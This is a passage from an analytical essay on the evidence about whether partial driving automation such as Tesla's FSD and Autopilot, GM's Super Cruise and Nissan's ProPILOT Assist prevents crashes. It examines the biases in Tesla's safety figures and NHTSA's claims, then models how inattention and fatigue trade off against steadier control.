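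The formula gives another reason to doubt that ProPILOT Assist caused the Rogue's lower crash rates. A system that is on for 20% of miles can't prevent more than about 20% of crashes, even if nobody crashes while using it. To account for a 26% reduction in rear-end crashes, owners would have to use ProPILOT Assist for at least 26% of their highway miles, even if they never hit the car ahead while it was on.

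The formula assumes that miles driven with the system on would be as dangerous as other miles if the system were off. But LeBlanc and colleagues found that drivers used Super Cruise more in light traffic and on straighter roads. Suppose drivers use a system for 40% of their miles, and those miles would be half as dangerous as the others without it. Those miles would account for only 25% of the crashes expected without the system. A 50% increase in the crash rate during use would raise the fleet ratio to about 1.13, rather than the 1.20 that the formula gives.

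### The share of crashes at stake

Partial automation can prevent only a small share of all crashes, because highways are already relatively safe. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had 10% of the crashes. Cicchino reports that 6% of police-reported crashes that year were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates.

If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of police-reported crashes. The real limit is lower, because emergency braking and lane departure prevention already stop some of these crashes. The limit may be higher for deaths, since crashes at highway speeds tend to be more severe.

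Harm would be just as hard to see in national totals. At the same level of use, a 50% increase in the rate of these crashes while the system was on would raise the total number of crashes by about 1.5%, which ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide.

### What a finding of no difference means

These studies have not demonstrated that partial automation prevents crashes. They can detect a large benefit from a system that is always ready to act, as the results for emergency braking show. The Rogue's lower crash rates looked like a benefit of partial automation, but Cicchino found that the rates were also lower on slow roads, where drivers are less likely to use the system.

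But the studies can't rule out moderate harm either. The BMW result for lane departures is compatible with a fleet ratio as high as 1.17. Nobody recorded how often these owners used the system. If they used it for 40% of their highway miles, a ratio of 1.17 would mean that the system raised the rate of lane departures by about 43% while it was on. At 18% use, the increase would be 94%. But at 18% use, the same data are also compatible with the system preventing every lane departure while it was on.

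IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats." This is a fair warning to anyone who buys it for safety, but unlike heated seats, partial automation can tempt drivers to look away from the road. Cicchino concluded more cautiously that there was no convincing evidence of a safety benefit, and she wants safeguards in case the systems increase the risk of a crash.

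The BMWs and Rogues also had early systems that required hands on the wheel, so the results may not apply to the systems on sale in 2026. Newer cars may be hard to study in the same way because, as carmakers make partial automation standard, researchers will have fewer otherwise identical cars without it to compare.

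## Comparing miles with the system on and off

If drivers seldom use the system, comparing cars that have it with cars that don't can hide an effect. Comparing crashes per mile with the system on and off avoids this problem. It also seems fair, because the same kinds of car cover both sets of miles and the same sensors record the crashes. Tesla publishes a comparison like this, based on billions of miles.

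The weakness is that drivers tend to turn the system on where driving is already easy.

### How a useless system can look safe

Suppose a system has no effect on safety, so drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and three per million in town whether it is on or off. Suppose also that highways account for 90% of the miles driven with the system on but only 40% of the miles driven with it off.

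| System | Calculation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| On | (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) | 1.2 |
| Off | (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 3) | 2.2 |

The system seems to prevent 45% of crashes, although it has no effect on crash risk. Even if it made drivers 50% more likely to crash on every road, it would look beneficial, because the crash rate with it on would be 1.8, still 18% below the rate with it off.

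Collecting more miles would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error. Comparing highway miles with highway miles, and town with town, would remove it in this example. That would not be enough if drivers also used the system only on the easier highway miles, such as those in daylight or light traffic.

### Tesla's figures

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's February figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in North America. Tesla counts a crash as a major collision if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, regardless of who is at fault. It uses "active safety" to mean crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking.

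| Driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD on | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Manual, with active safety | Over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
| Manual, without active safety | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles, as Tesla estimates | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

The first two rows are the better comparison because the third covers mostly very old Teslas. Cars with FSD on had about 59% fewer major collisions per mile than cars driven manually with active safety. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the distance between major collisions with FSD on had risen to 5.5 million miles by July. It also gives Tesla's first results from five European Union countries, with no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometers of highway driving. That is a good start, but the true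 rate could still be as high as one per 14 million kilometers.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup." One advantage is that the cars all report crashes through the same system, whereas police reports miss many crashes. But the manual miles include those of owners who never use FSD, and these owners may drive differently from people who pay for it.

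Tesla gave European regulators more detail in its *Article 39*. In North America in 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety. When Tesla compared similar roads, FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on major through roads, 50% fewer on busy urban streets and 40% fewer on local streets. However, Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer and described no such limit for the manual group. It also acknowledged that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was.

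A rough calculation suggests that the mix of roads explains only part of the 59% difference. In November 2025, Tesla reported one major collision per 5 million highway miles for manual driving with active safety. Combined with the overall figure of one per 2.2 million miles, this implies about one per 1.5 million miles on other roads. If FSD had no effect on collisions on either kind of road, its overall rate would be only 18% below the manual rate, because more of its miles are on highways. After adjusting for the mix of roads, FSD's rate is still about half the manual rate.

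The mix of roads explains only a small part of FSD's advantage. If FSD had no benefit, other factors would have to make manual miles about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same kind of road. Together, newer cars, more careful owners, better weather, and drivers who take over before the hard parts could account for a difference that large. Tesla's data can't show how much of the remaining difference FSD caused.

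### Goodall's adjustment of the Autopilot figures

The mix of roads mattered much more for Autopilot, which Tesla intended mainly for highways. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, in which the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot than with active safety features alone.

Tesla did not publish the mix of roads, so Goodall took it from MIT's study of Autopilot users. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which he treated as freeways, made up 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles. In a separate naturalistic study of about 3,500 drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways. He used this ratio to recalculate both crash rates as if 28% of the miles were on freeways, the same share as in the naturalistic study.

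In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it, a reduction of 51%. The adjusted rates were 38.6 and 49.5, a reduction of 22%. Across all eleven quarters, the average reduction fell from 43% to 10% after adjustment, and in two of them the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot on.

Even the 10% depends heavily on how much more dangerous the other roads are. If they have k times as many crashes per mile as freeways, then:

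adjusted rate ratio = 0.57 × (0.30 + 0.70k) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07k)

| Risk on other roads, relative to freeways (k) | Crash rate with Autopilot on, after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26% lower |
| 2.01 | About 10% lower |
| 3 | 20% higher |

The last row is plausible. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, cites Tesla's estimate that average American drivers have a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere, a ratio of almost 3. Tesla derived that ratio from its own manually driven cars. Its definition of a highway probably differs from Goodall's, and the data are more recent, so this does not prove that Autopilot was harmful. But Goodall's 10% is too fragile to count as evidence of a benefit.

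Goodall also adjusted for age. In the survey he used, 0.7% of Tesla owners were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and people that young crash about twice as often as average. If Tesla drivers had the same age distribution as licensed American drivers, the reported crash rates would be about 11% higher. The adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with other cars, but it has little effect on the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall had to assume the same ages for both.

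Tesla's choice of categories can affect the comparison as much as the roads do. In January 2023 it stopped reporting manual driving with and without active safety separately and began giving a single manual rate. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) found that the new manual rates were close to the old rates without active safety. This is odd because emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. The revised manual rate for the first quarter of 2021 was 101.6 crashes per 100 million miles, while the earlier rate with active safety was 48.8. Autopilot's apparent advantage in that quarter rose from 51% to 79%. Goodall considered several explanations, including unusual definitions and missing data, but could not tell which was right.

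### The average American car

In its boldest claims, Tesla compares FSD with American driving in general. It advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions," and its executives have called FSD ten times safer. To estimate the American average, Tesla divides all the miles driven in the United States by the number of vehicles in crashes that left at least one passenger vehicle needing a tow.

Reuters (2026) pointed out in May that many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla was therefore comparing its own more serious crashes with a set that also included milder ones, although the same federal data show which crashes set off airbags. At Reuters' request, Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, counted only airbag crashes in both groups. Tesla's tenfold advantage, which covered Autopilot as well as FSD, fell to about threefold.

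The same correction would change Tesla's February estimate for all US vehicles from one major collision every 660,000 miles to roughly one every 2 million. Teslas driven manually with active safety features had one every 2.2 million miles. By this measure, they are hardly safer than the average US vehicle, even though they are much newer.

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to Reuters. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that any new car is much safer than one that old. He says it would be better to compare Teslas using FSD with the same kind of Tesla with FSD off. In Tesla's November 2025 highway figures, cars with FSD on went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as Teslas driven manually with active safety.

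Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. On its methodology page, it concedes that its assumptions could make the American average too high or too low, and that many crashes go unreported to the police. Tesla reasonably treats the comparison with that average as secondary to the comparison within its fleet, but that is a good reason not to advertise the larger number.

### Easy miles and missing crashes

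Koopman's other objections also apply to the comparison within Tesla's fleet. One is that drivers use FSD for easier miles. He cites reports, for example, that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. If it always does so, the miles driven in glare count as manual driving.

Tesla's data may also leave out some of the worst crashes. The cars report crashes automatically, and a violent impact can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. Missing crashes make Teslas look safer than they are, whether FSD is on or off. They would distort the comparison between the two only if a larger share were missing for one than for the other. That could happen if crashes with FSD on tend to happen at higher speeds, for instance because more of them are on highways.

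Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. He is right that Tesla's report can't answer this question, but some of his objections are much weaker against the comparison within the fleet than against the sevenfold claim.

Tesla could use a negative control to test how much easier the FSD miles are. FSD has little effect on whether another car hits a Tesla that has been stopped at a red light for some time. If these collisions are also half as frequent per mile with FSD on, on the same kind of road, FSD miles are probably easier or less exposed to traffic. If they are equally frequent with FSD on and off, Tesla's case becomes much stronger.

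### Who owns a crash after the driver takes over?

Suppose a driver looks up, sees a stalled truck and brakes hard. Braking turns the system off, and she hits the truck two seconds later. Counting this as a manual-driving crash would be misleading, because the system was on until she braked. Tesla therefore counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. In a passage about Autopilot quoted by InsideEVs, Tesla says it uses this rule to "ensure our statistics are conservative."

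Tesla's five-second cutoff may be too short. A driver who takes back control eight seconds before impact may still be working out what is happening when she crashes, but Tesla would count the crash as manual. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of impact.

But 30 seconds is too long for some crashes. A driver might turn the system off to leave the highway, then run a stop sign 25 seconds later. Goodall notes that drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to exit, when crashes are more likely. A long window counts crashes from the ordinary dangers of exits against the system, while a short one makes the system look safer because the driver handles those dangers.

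Lengthening the window moves crashes from the manual total to the FSD total. Suppose 200 of the major collisions that Tesla counted as manual in February happened between 5 and 30 seconds after a driver turned FSD off. Counting them as FSD crashes would reduce FSD's apparent advantage from 59% to 48%. Eliminating the advantage would require moving about 1,050 crashes, more than the 830 that Tesla originally attributed to FSD. The window could therefore exaggerate the benefit considerably, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

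Tesla also gives drivers a five-second grace period in the score it uses to predict their crash risk. According to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the score ignores driving while the system is on and for five seconds after it turns off.

No single cutoff can sort every crash correctly. It would be more useful to publish the number of crashes in each second after a takeover, along with how often drivers crash at similar exits and lane changes when they have driven by hand throughout. A higher crash rate in the first ten or fifteen seconds after a takeover than in the manual driving would suggest that the takeover, or the inattention before it, was partly to blame.

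### The 40% claim of 2017

In January 2017, NHTSA announced that the rate of Tesla crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40% after the cars got Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. It compared the crash rate before installation with the rate afterward, counting all miles whether or not drivers were using Autosteer. This design avoids the problem of drivers using Autosteer mainly on easy miles, but it requires knowing how far each car had traveled when it got the software.

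NHTSA did not have full mileage data for most of the cars. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research company, sued for the data and received them in November 2018. Its reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), grouped the cars by how much was known about their mileage.

| Mileage at installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
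|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Known only within a range | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a later reading available | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading; NHTSA assumed Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All, including a few others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

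NHTSA's totals give 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer was installed and 0.81 after, a fall of 39%. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes were in two groups of cars for which NHTSA counted no miles before installation, which inflated the earlier rate. Without those groups, the fall is about 11%. Even that is too large, because in one of the remaining groups NHTSA left out miles that it couldn't place before or after installation, and these were 2.6 times the earlier miles that it counted.

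Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes. A car destroyed before Autosteer became available would not be in the data, which makes the rate before installation look too low. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, which made it doubt the data. The reanalysis discredited the 40% claim but did not provide a reliable estimate to replace it. NHTSA had already called its own assessment "cursory" by May 2018.

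### Federal counts without miles

Since 2021, an NHTSA order that includes the 30-second rule has required carmakers to report crashes of cars with Level 2 systems. A crash counts only if someone is injured or killed or a vehicle is towed. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla drivers had a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026).

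These numbers do not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than Ford's or GM's. NHTSA doesn't require carmakers to report how many miles people drive with the systems on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla probably has more of these miles than any other carmaker. Companies also only have to report the crashes they know about. A company whose cars send an alert after a crash will learn of more crashes than one that waits for a complaint or a lawsuit, so it can look more dangerous because its records are better.

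The reports also differ in what the public can read. Tesla blacks out the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the road was one the system was designed for. Without the description, outsiders usually can't tell whether a Tesla drove into a stopped truck or another driver ran into the Tesla. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions.

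A growing crash count can be misleading if people are also driving more with the system on. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post, reports 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments in the federal reports for January to September 2026. Crashes on highways were up 160% from a year earlier, and those elsewhere were up 186%. The mix of roads also affects crash rates, and can make a useless system look safe or an unchanged one look worse. The post notes that the share of FSD miles away from highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If other roads are three times as dangerous as highways, that change alone would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7%, even if FSD became no worse on either kind of road.

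The 950 crashes also allow a rough check on Tesla's claims. Early in 2026, drivers averaged over 20 million FSD miles a day. At 20 million a day for nine months, they would have covered about 5.5 billion miles, or 5.7 million per reported airbag crash. That is close to Tesla's claimed 5.5 million, even though the federal rule uses a 30-second window, so the five-second window does not appear to hide a large number of crashes. But the match may be partly luck, because the crashes include some with Autopilot, the miles may include some outside the United States, and daily use probably grew during the year. Tesla also supplies both sets of numbers, so a crash it never learned about would be missing from both.

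In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require carmakers to report miles, road types and operating conditions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safety claims and five-second window, and why it lets Tesla redact so much. NHTSA has described the reports as an early warning of defects and not as a way to compare companies. That is a fair defense of the current system, but adding miles would make the reports useful for both purposes at little extra cost, since companies like Tesla already record mileage.

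### Hard braking

Because crashes are rare, researchers can use hard braking, which is thousands of times more frequent, as a surrogate measure. In *Article 39*, Tesla defines hard braking as slowing by at least 3 meters per second every second (about 7 mph per second). From June to September 2025, cars in North America braked this hard 0.77 times per 1,000 highway miles with FSD on, and 1.85 times when driven manually with active safety. On other roads, the rates were 3.1 and 16.3.

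There are too many events for chance to explain these differences, but they could still arise because the miles driven with the system on were easier. A better-matched comparison would count only stretches where the system could have been on, as LeBlanc and colleagues did when they measured use of Super Cruise. Adaptive cruise control was managing the speed on those stretches whether or not Super Cruise was steering, so comparing hard braking with and without Super Cruise there would come closer to isolating the effect of automatic steering. Even then, drivers might turn Super Cruise on when traffic was lightest.

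It is also unclear how well hard braking predicts crashes when the car does much of the braking. An engineer can program a car to brake gently, which lowers the number of hard-braking events without necessarily making the car better at detecting a stalled truck. A driver who brakes hard to correct the system's mistake also turns the system off, so a careless analyst could count the event as manual driving.

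Tesla reports 67% fewer fatigue events on highways with FSD on than in manual driving, which seems to contradict the experiments in which automation made people sleepier. The comparison is similarly flawed, because Tesla did not adjust for time of day and its cars have prompted drowsy drivers to turn FSD on. When a driver follows that prompt, Tesla may already have counted the drowsiness that triggered it as a fatigue event in manual driving.

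The worst failures of supervision might involve no braking. In the Swedish test-track experiments, none of the 21 drivers who hit the obstacle braked first. A count of hard braking would not include crashes like theirs, so the count could fall even as drivers using the system became more likely to run into stopped vehicles.

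## Weighing lost attention against reduced fatigue

Drivers tend to look away from the road more when partial automation is on. Owners say it leaves them less tired, while experiments more often find that it makes drivers sleepier. These effects are hard to weigh against each other because researchers measure attention by how long glances last, and fatigue by sleepiness ratings or eyelid closures. Comparing them requires converting both into crash risk.

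### A combined model

Take a driver who is alert, attentive and driving by hand, and call her crash risk per mile 1. If she is fatigued for a share p of her miles, and her risk on those miles is f times as high, her average risk is:

(1 − p) + (p × f) = 1 + p(f − 1)

Inattention works the same way, with a share q of miles and a relative risk i. The last input, c, is the effect of the car's steadier control. It equals 1 in manual driving, and is below 1 with the system on if steadier control prevents crashes. Multiplying the three gives:

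relative risk = c × [1 + p(f − 1)] × [1 + q(i − 1)]

The inputs in the next table are hypothetical. Fatigue makes a crash four times as likely (f = 4) and inattention makes it twice as likely (i = 2).

| Driving | Fatigued miles (p) | Inattentive miles (q) | Relative risk if c = 1 | c needed to match manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5% | 20% | 1.38 | – |
| Automated, less fatigue | 3% | 30% | 1.42 | 0.97 |
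| Automated, more fatigue | 7% | 30% | 1.57 | 0.88 |

The system's steadier control has to prevent about 3% of crashes to make up for the lost attention if the system reduces fatigue, and about 12% if it adds to fatigue.

With these inputs, an extra percentage point of fatigued driving does about as much harm as three extra points of inattentive driving. But drivers are tired on only a small share of their miles, so reducing fatigue can't easily make up for lost attention. To cancel a rise in inattention from 20% to 30%, fatigue would have to fall from 5% of miles to about 2%.

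The formula assumes that tired drivers are no more likely than others to be inattentive, and that a driver who is both tired and inattentive has eight times the normal risk. If a manual driver were always inattentive when tired, perhaps because she used her phone to stay awake, her relative risk would be 1.50 instead of 1.38. If she were never tired and inattentive at the same time, it would be 1.35.

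### How dangerous drowsiness is

Researchers usually estimate f and i from naturalistic studies by comparing the seconds before crashes with randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. They calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a driver was drowsy (or looking away) before a crash divided by the same odds in ordinary driving. Because crashes are rare, the odds ratio closely approximates the relative risk, according to a presentation by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI).

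*The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) used 18 months of recordings from the 100-Car Study. *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* (Dingus) reports on 905 crashes from SHRP 2, the largest study of this kind, which recorded 3,542 drivers over 32 million miles. A third estimate follows from two figures that Macek gives: drivers are drowsy for 1.57% of driving but in 17.6% of fatal crashes.

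| Source | Drowsy share of driving | Relative risk when drowsy | Crashes prevented if drowsy driving fell by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klauer and colleagues | 4% | 4 to 6 | 4% to 7% |
| Dingus | 6% | 1.7 or 2.8 | 2% or 4% |
| Macek's figures | 1.57% | About 13 | 7% |

The 40% matches the hypothetical fall from 5% to 3% of miles. The last column varies much less than the relative risks because studies that define drowsiness more strictly find less of it but a higher relative risk. On these estimates, a fall of this size would prevent at most about 7% of crashes.

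Dingus's study supports two relative risks for drowsy driving, depending on the comparison group. Drivers were drowsy before about 10% of crashes and during about 6% of ordinary driving, which implies a ratio of 1.7. The published ratio is higher, at 2.8, because it compares drowsy drivers with "model" drivers, who were alert, attentive and sober. The combined model already has a separate term for inattention, so using 2.8 would partly count inattention twice.

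The other two rows have problems too. Klauer and colleagues sampled ordinary driving only from cars that had been in a crash, near-crash or lesser incident, so 4% may not be typical of all drivers. The ratio of 13 combines a statistical model of fatal crashes with a separate estimate of how often people drive drowsy, and the two may rest on different definitions of drowsiness.

### How dangerous looking away is

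Klauer and colleagues found that looking away for more than two seconds in total at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined rear-end situations in SHRP 2 and got a similar result, an odds ratio of 2.1 for crashes. Both studies counted glances over about six seconds, from just before the trouble began until just after.

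These averages cover glances that differ widely in risk, depending on their timing and purpose. In the National Academies analysis, drivers whose eyes were off the road throughout the two seconds around the start of the trouble had 9.3 times the odds of a crash, though this estimate is based on few crashes. Klauer and colleagues found that mirror checks and similar glances were associated with less than half the usual risk, probably because drivers who make them are alert.

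The values of q and i must also use the same definition of inattention. Drivers in the 100-Car Study were doing some secondary task in 54% of ordinary moments. *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (Han, Guo and Klauer, 2023) reports that drivers in SHRP 2 took a single glance away from the road of more than two seconds in only about 1% of the six-second samples. Combining the 54% with a risk ratio for long glances would greatly exaggerate the danger.

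Han and colleagues also separated highways without traffic signals from other roads. The table gives their odds ratios for crashes, excluding tire strikes.

| Eyes off the road, within six seconds | Highways | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 seconds in total | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| A single glance of 2 to 3 seconds | 2.5 | 7.2 |

If partial automation tripled the share of driving with a long single glance, from 1% to 3%, crashes would rise by about 3% on highways and about 12% on other roads, given these ratios. Lost attention may therefore matter more for a system like Full Self-Driving, which people also use on city streets, than for one that works only on highways. The highway ratios are probably imprecise, since such long glances preceded only 3.2% of highway crashes.

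### Do the ratios hold when the car steers itself?

The weakest part of the calculation is that all these ratios come mainly from manual driving. In the National Academies analysis, the dangerous situations usually began when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. Adaptive cruise control normally slows the car when that happens, so looking away should be much less dangerous then with the system on.

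But i could rise even if the system makes inattentive drivers safer. Suppose attentive manual drivers have 10 crashes over some distance and inattentive ones have 20, so i is 2. If partial automation prevents every crash with a braking car, 4 crashes remain among attentive drivers and 12 among inattentive ones. Both groups are safer, but i rises to 3 because only the driver can deal with the remaining hazards. In the model, the benefit to attentive drivers appears as a lower c, here 0.4.

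The next table gives the c needed to break even for different values of i with the system on, using the earlier hypothetical shares and keeping the manual risk at 1.38. The lowest value of i, 1.3, is what Han and colleagues found for looking away for two to three seconds on highways when they included near-crashes.

| i with the system on | c needed, with less fatigue | c needed, with more fatigue |
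|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

A c above 1 means that the system could control the car slightly worse than an attentive driver without raising the overall risk of a crash. The answer depends more on how dangerous inattention is with the system on than on whether the system makes drivers more or less tired. Researchers have put much more effort into measuring how often drivers look away than how much looking away adds to the risk when the car is steering.

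Some of the danger may come from drivers who are watching the road. Dingus reports that very few of the 905 SHRP 2 crashes involved a driver who was looking ahead and simply failed to react in time. This may be a much bigger problem with automation, since 21 of the 76 drivers on the Swedish test track hit an obstacle they were looking at. A study that measures q with a camera would count those drivers as attentive.

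Manual drivers also protect themselves by choosing when to look away. They tend to pause a secondary task when a hazard is urgent and to switch between the task and the road more often when it is less urgent, according to earlier research summarized in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022). The ratios for manual driving already include this protection. A driver who expects the car to handle a hazard may not see it as urgent, and may carry on with her message.

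The same problem applies to f, since lane centering could make nodding off either less dangerous or more so.

Some evidence suggests that c is below 1. Cicchino cites LeBlanc and colleagues' finding that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control alone, under similar conditions. But drivers' attention also affects how often they brake hard, so this finding doesn't measure steadier control alone.

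### Gaze studies against crash records

Researchers could compare the predictions of gaze studies with actual crashes instead of using risk ratios. Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024) reviewed both kinds of evidence in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*. They found that studies of drivers' behavior gave mixed results, while every statistically significant result from crash data pointed to fewer crashes. They saw no indication that changes in behavior had increased crashes overall.

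All four authors worked at Exponent, a consulting firm. Kristin Lennox, the lead author, testified for Tesla in October 2023 at the first American wrongful-death trial over Autopilot, according to Daily Journal's *Plaintiffs’ attorney grills Tesla expert over research methods* (2023). Ryan Harrington, a corporate vice president at the firm (Exponent, 2026), was also an expert for Tesla in a Florida lawsuit, according to a 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. These ties are a good reason to check the review's numbers, though they don't make it wrong.

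The review contrasts two studies of driver behavior. In Morando and colleagues' study, 64% of glances were at the road ahead with Autopilot on, compared with 76% in manual driving. In Shutko and colleagues' study, drivers kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on, which the researchers considered similar to manual driving.

Much of the crash evidence comes from insurance claims. HLDI found significant reductions in at least one type of claim for Tesla, BMW and Audi cars with partial automation, but not for Nissans. The BMW reduction is weak evidence that partial automation helps, because lane centering added almost nothing to it.

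The review's new analysis applies Goodall's adjustment for the mix of roads to Tesla's figures. It estimates what the manual crash rate would be if people drove only on highways and compares that rate with the Autopilot rate. At the start of the period, the Autopilot rate was about 21% lower (8.38 below a manual rate of 40.39), and the gap widened over time.

This result depends heavily on which version of Tesla's data one uses. Lennox and colleagues cite the May 2023 version of Tesla's safety page, which Tesla had by then revised to show much higher manual crash rates, a change Goodall could not explain. For the first quarter of 2021, applying the review's method to Goodall's inputs gives an Autopilot crash rate about 16% lower than the manual rate with the original figures and about 64% lower with the revised ones. The analysis also doesn't adjust for traffic or weather.

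The review's abstract also overstates its findings by saying that all the crash studies published so far "point to a reduction in risk." According to the body of the paper, none of the Super Cruise results was statistically significant and several of HLDI's were indeterminate. The review does not include Cicchino's study, which found no convincing evidence of a benefit.

Even if the crash studies were unbiased, most were too small to contradict the gaze studies. If every glance away from the road ahead doubled the risk, the change that Morando and colleagues measured would mean about 10% more crashes. A study would need more than 3,000 crashes to detect that increase reliably. Both kinds of study could also be right, if drivers pay less attention but steadier control prevents enough crashes to make up for it.

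Lennox and colleagues are right that glances are only a proxy for crashes. They also fairly criticize behavioral studies for having few participants, sometimes ten or even one, and for mixing partial automation with simpler systems.

### Who turns the system on, and when

Drivers tend to use partial automation on easy roads, which makes it look safer than it is. But if they also turn it on because they are tired, they may crash more often with it on even if it helps. Epidemiologists call this kind of bias confounding by indication. For example, people who take a drug may die more often than other people even if the drug works, because doctors prescribe it to people who are ill.

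For example, suppose a system has no effect on safety and drivers use it for half of all miles. Suppose also that drivers are tired on 5% of their miles, that tiredness makes a crash four times as likely, and that they turn the system on for 80% of those miles.

| System | Alert miles | Tired miles | Average relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 46 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Off | 49 | 1 | 1.06 |

The useless system appears to raise the crash rate by 17%.

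Tesla's prompts encourage drowsy drivers to use the system. One prompt, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," seems to appear while the driver is steering by hand, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Other drivers use the system because they have a long-term difficulty with driving. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night and says her car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. Such drivers might gain the most from automation and still crash more often than average.

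Adjusting for tiredness is difficult because, as Volvo Cars warns in its online manual, lane centering can hide the poor steering that would reveal it. Hours of sleep would be a useful extra measure, because the system can't change how long someone slept the night before. NHTSA summarizes a study of 4,571 crashes in which drivers who had slept less in the previous 24 hours had a higher risk of crashing.

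Results from drivers new to the system can also mislead researchers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that in the owners' data that Dunn and colleagues analyzed, the odds of a driver doing a visual or manual secondary task were 80% higher with the system on. If drivers did such tasks 20% of the time without the system, they would do them 31% of the time with it, close to the hypothetical 30%. But the newcomers in the same study were more likely to do secondary tasks when driving manually, so their data alone would have suggested that automation makes people more attentive.

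Simulators avoid the problem of drivers choosing when to use the system, but volunteers in a simulator can't get hurt and often have nothing else to do. Cooper and colleagues point out that much of the research on these systems uses simulators, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real roads. Simulators are a poor way to measure how often people get tired or look away. They work well for measuring how much this matters, because a researcher can stage the same hazard for attentive and distracted people, with and without automation, and estimate i directly. Researchers could then estimate p and q using cameras in real cars.

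### Designs that would help

Within-driver matching compares the same person with the system on and off, on the same road, at a similar hour and in similar traffic. This removes lasting differences between people, such as skill and eyesight, but not temporary ones, such as a bad night's sleep, unless the researchers measure those too. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study of more than 230 drivers should help, since researchers will check for drowsiness and for whether people turn the system on before doing something distracting.

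A case-crossover study starts from crashes. For each one, researchers note whether the system was on, then look at an earlier trip when the same driver passed through similar conditions without crashing. Only the pairs that differ are informative:

odds ratio = (pairs with the system on only at the crash) ÷ (pairs with it on only on the earlier trip)

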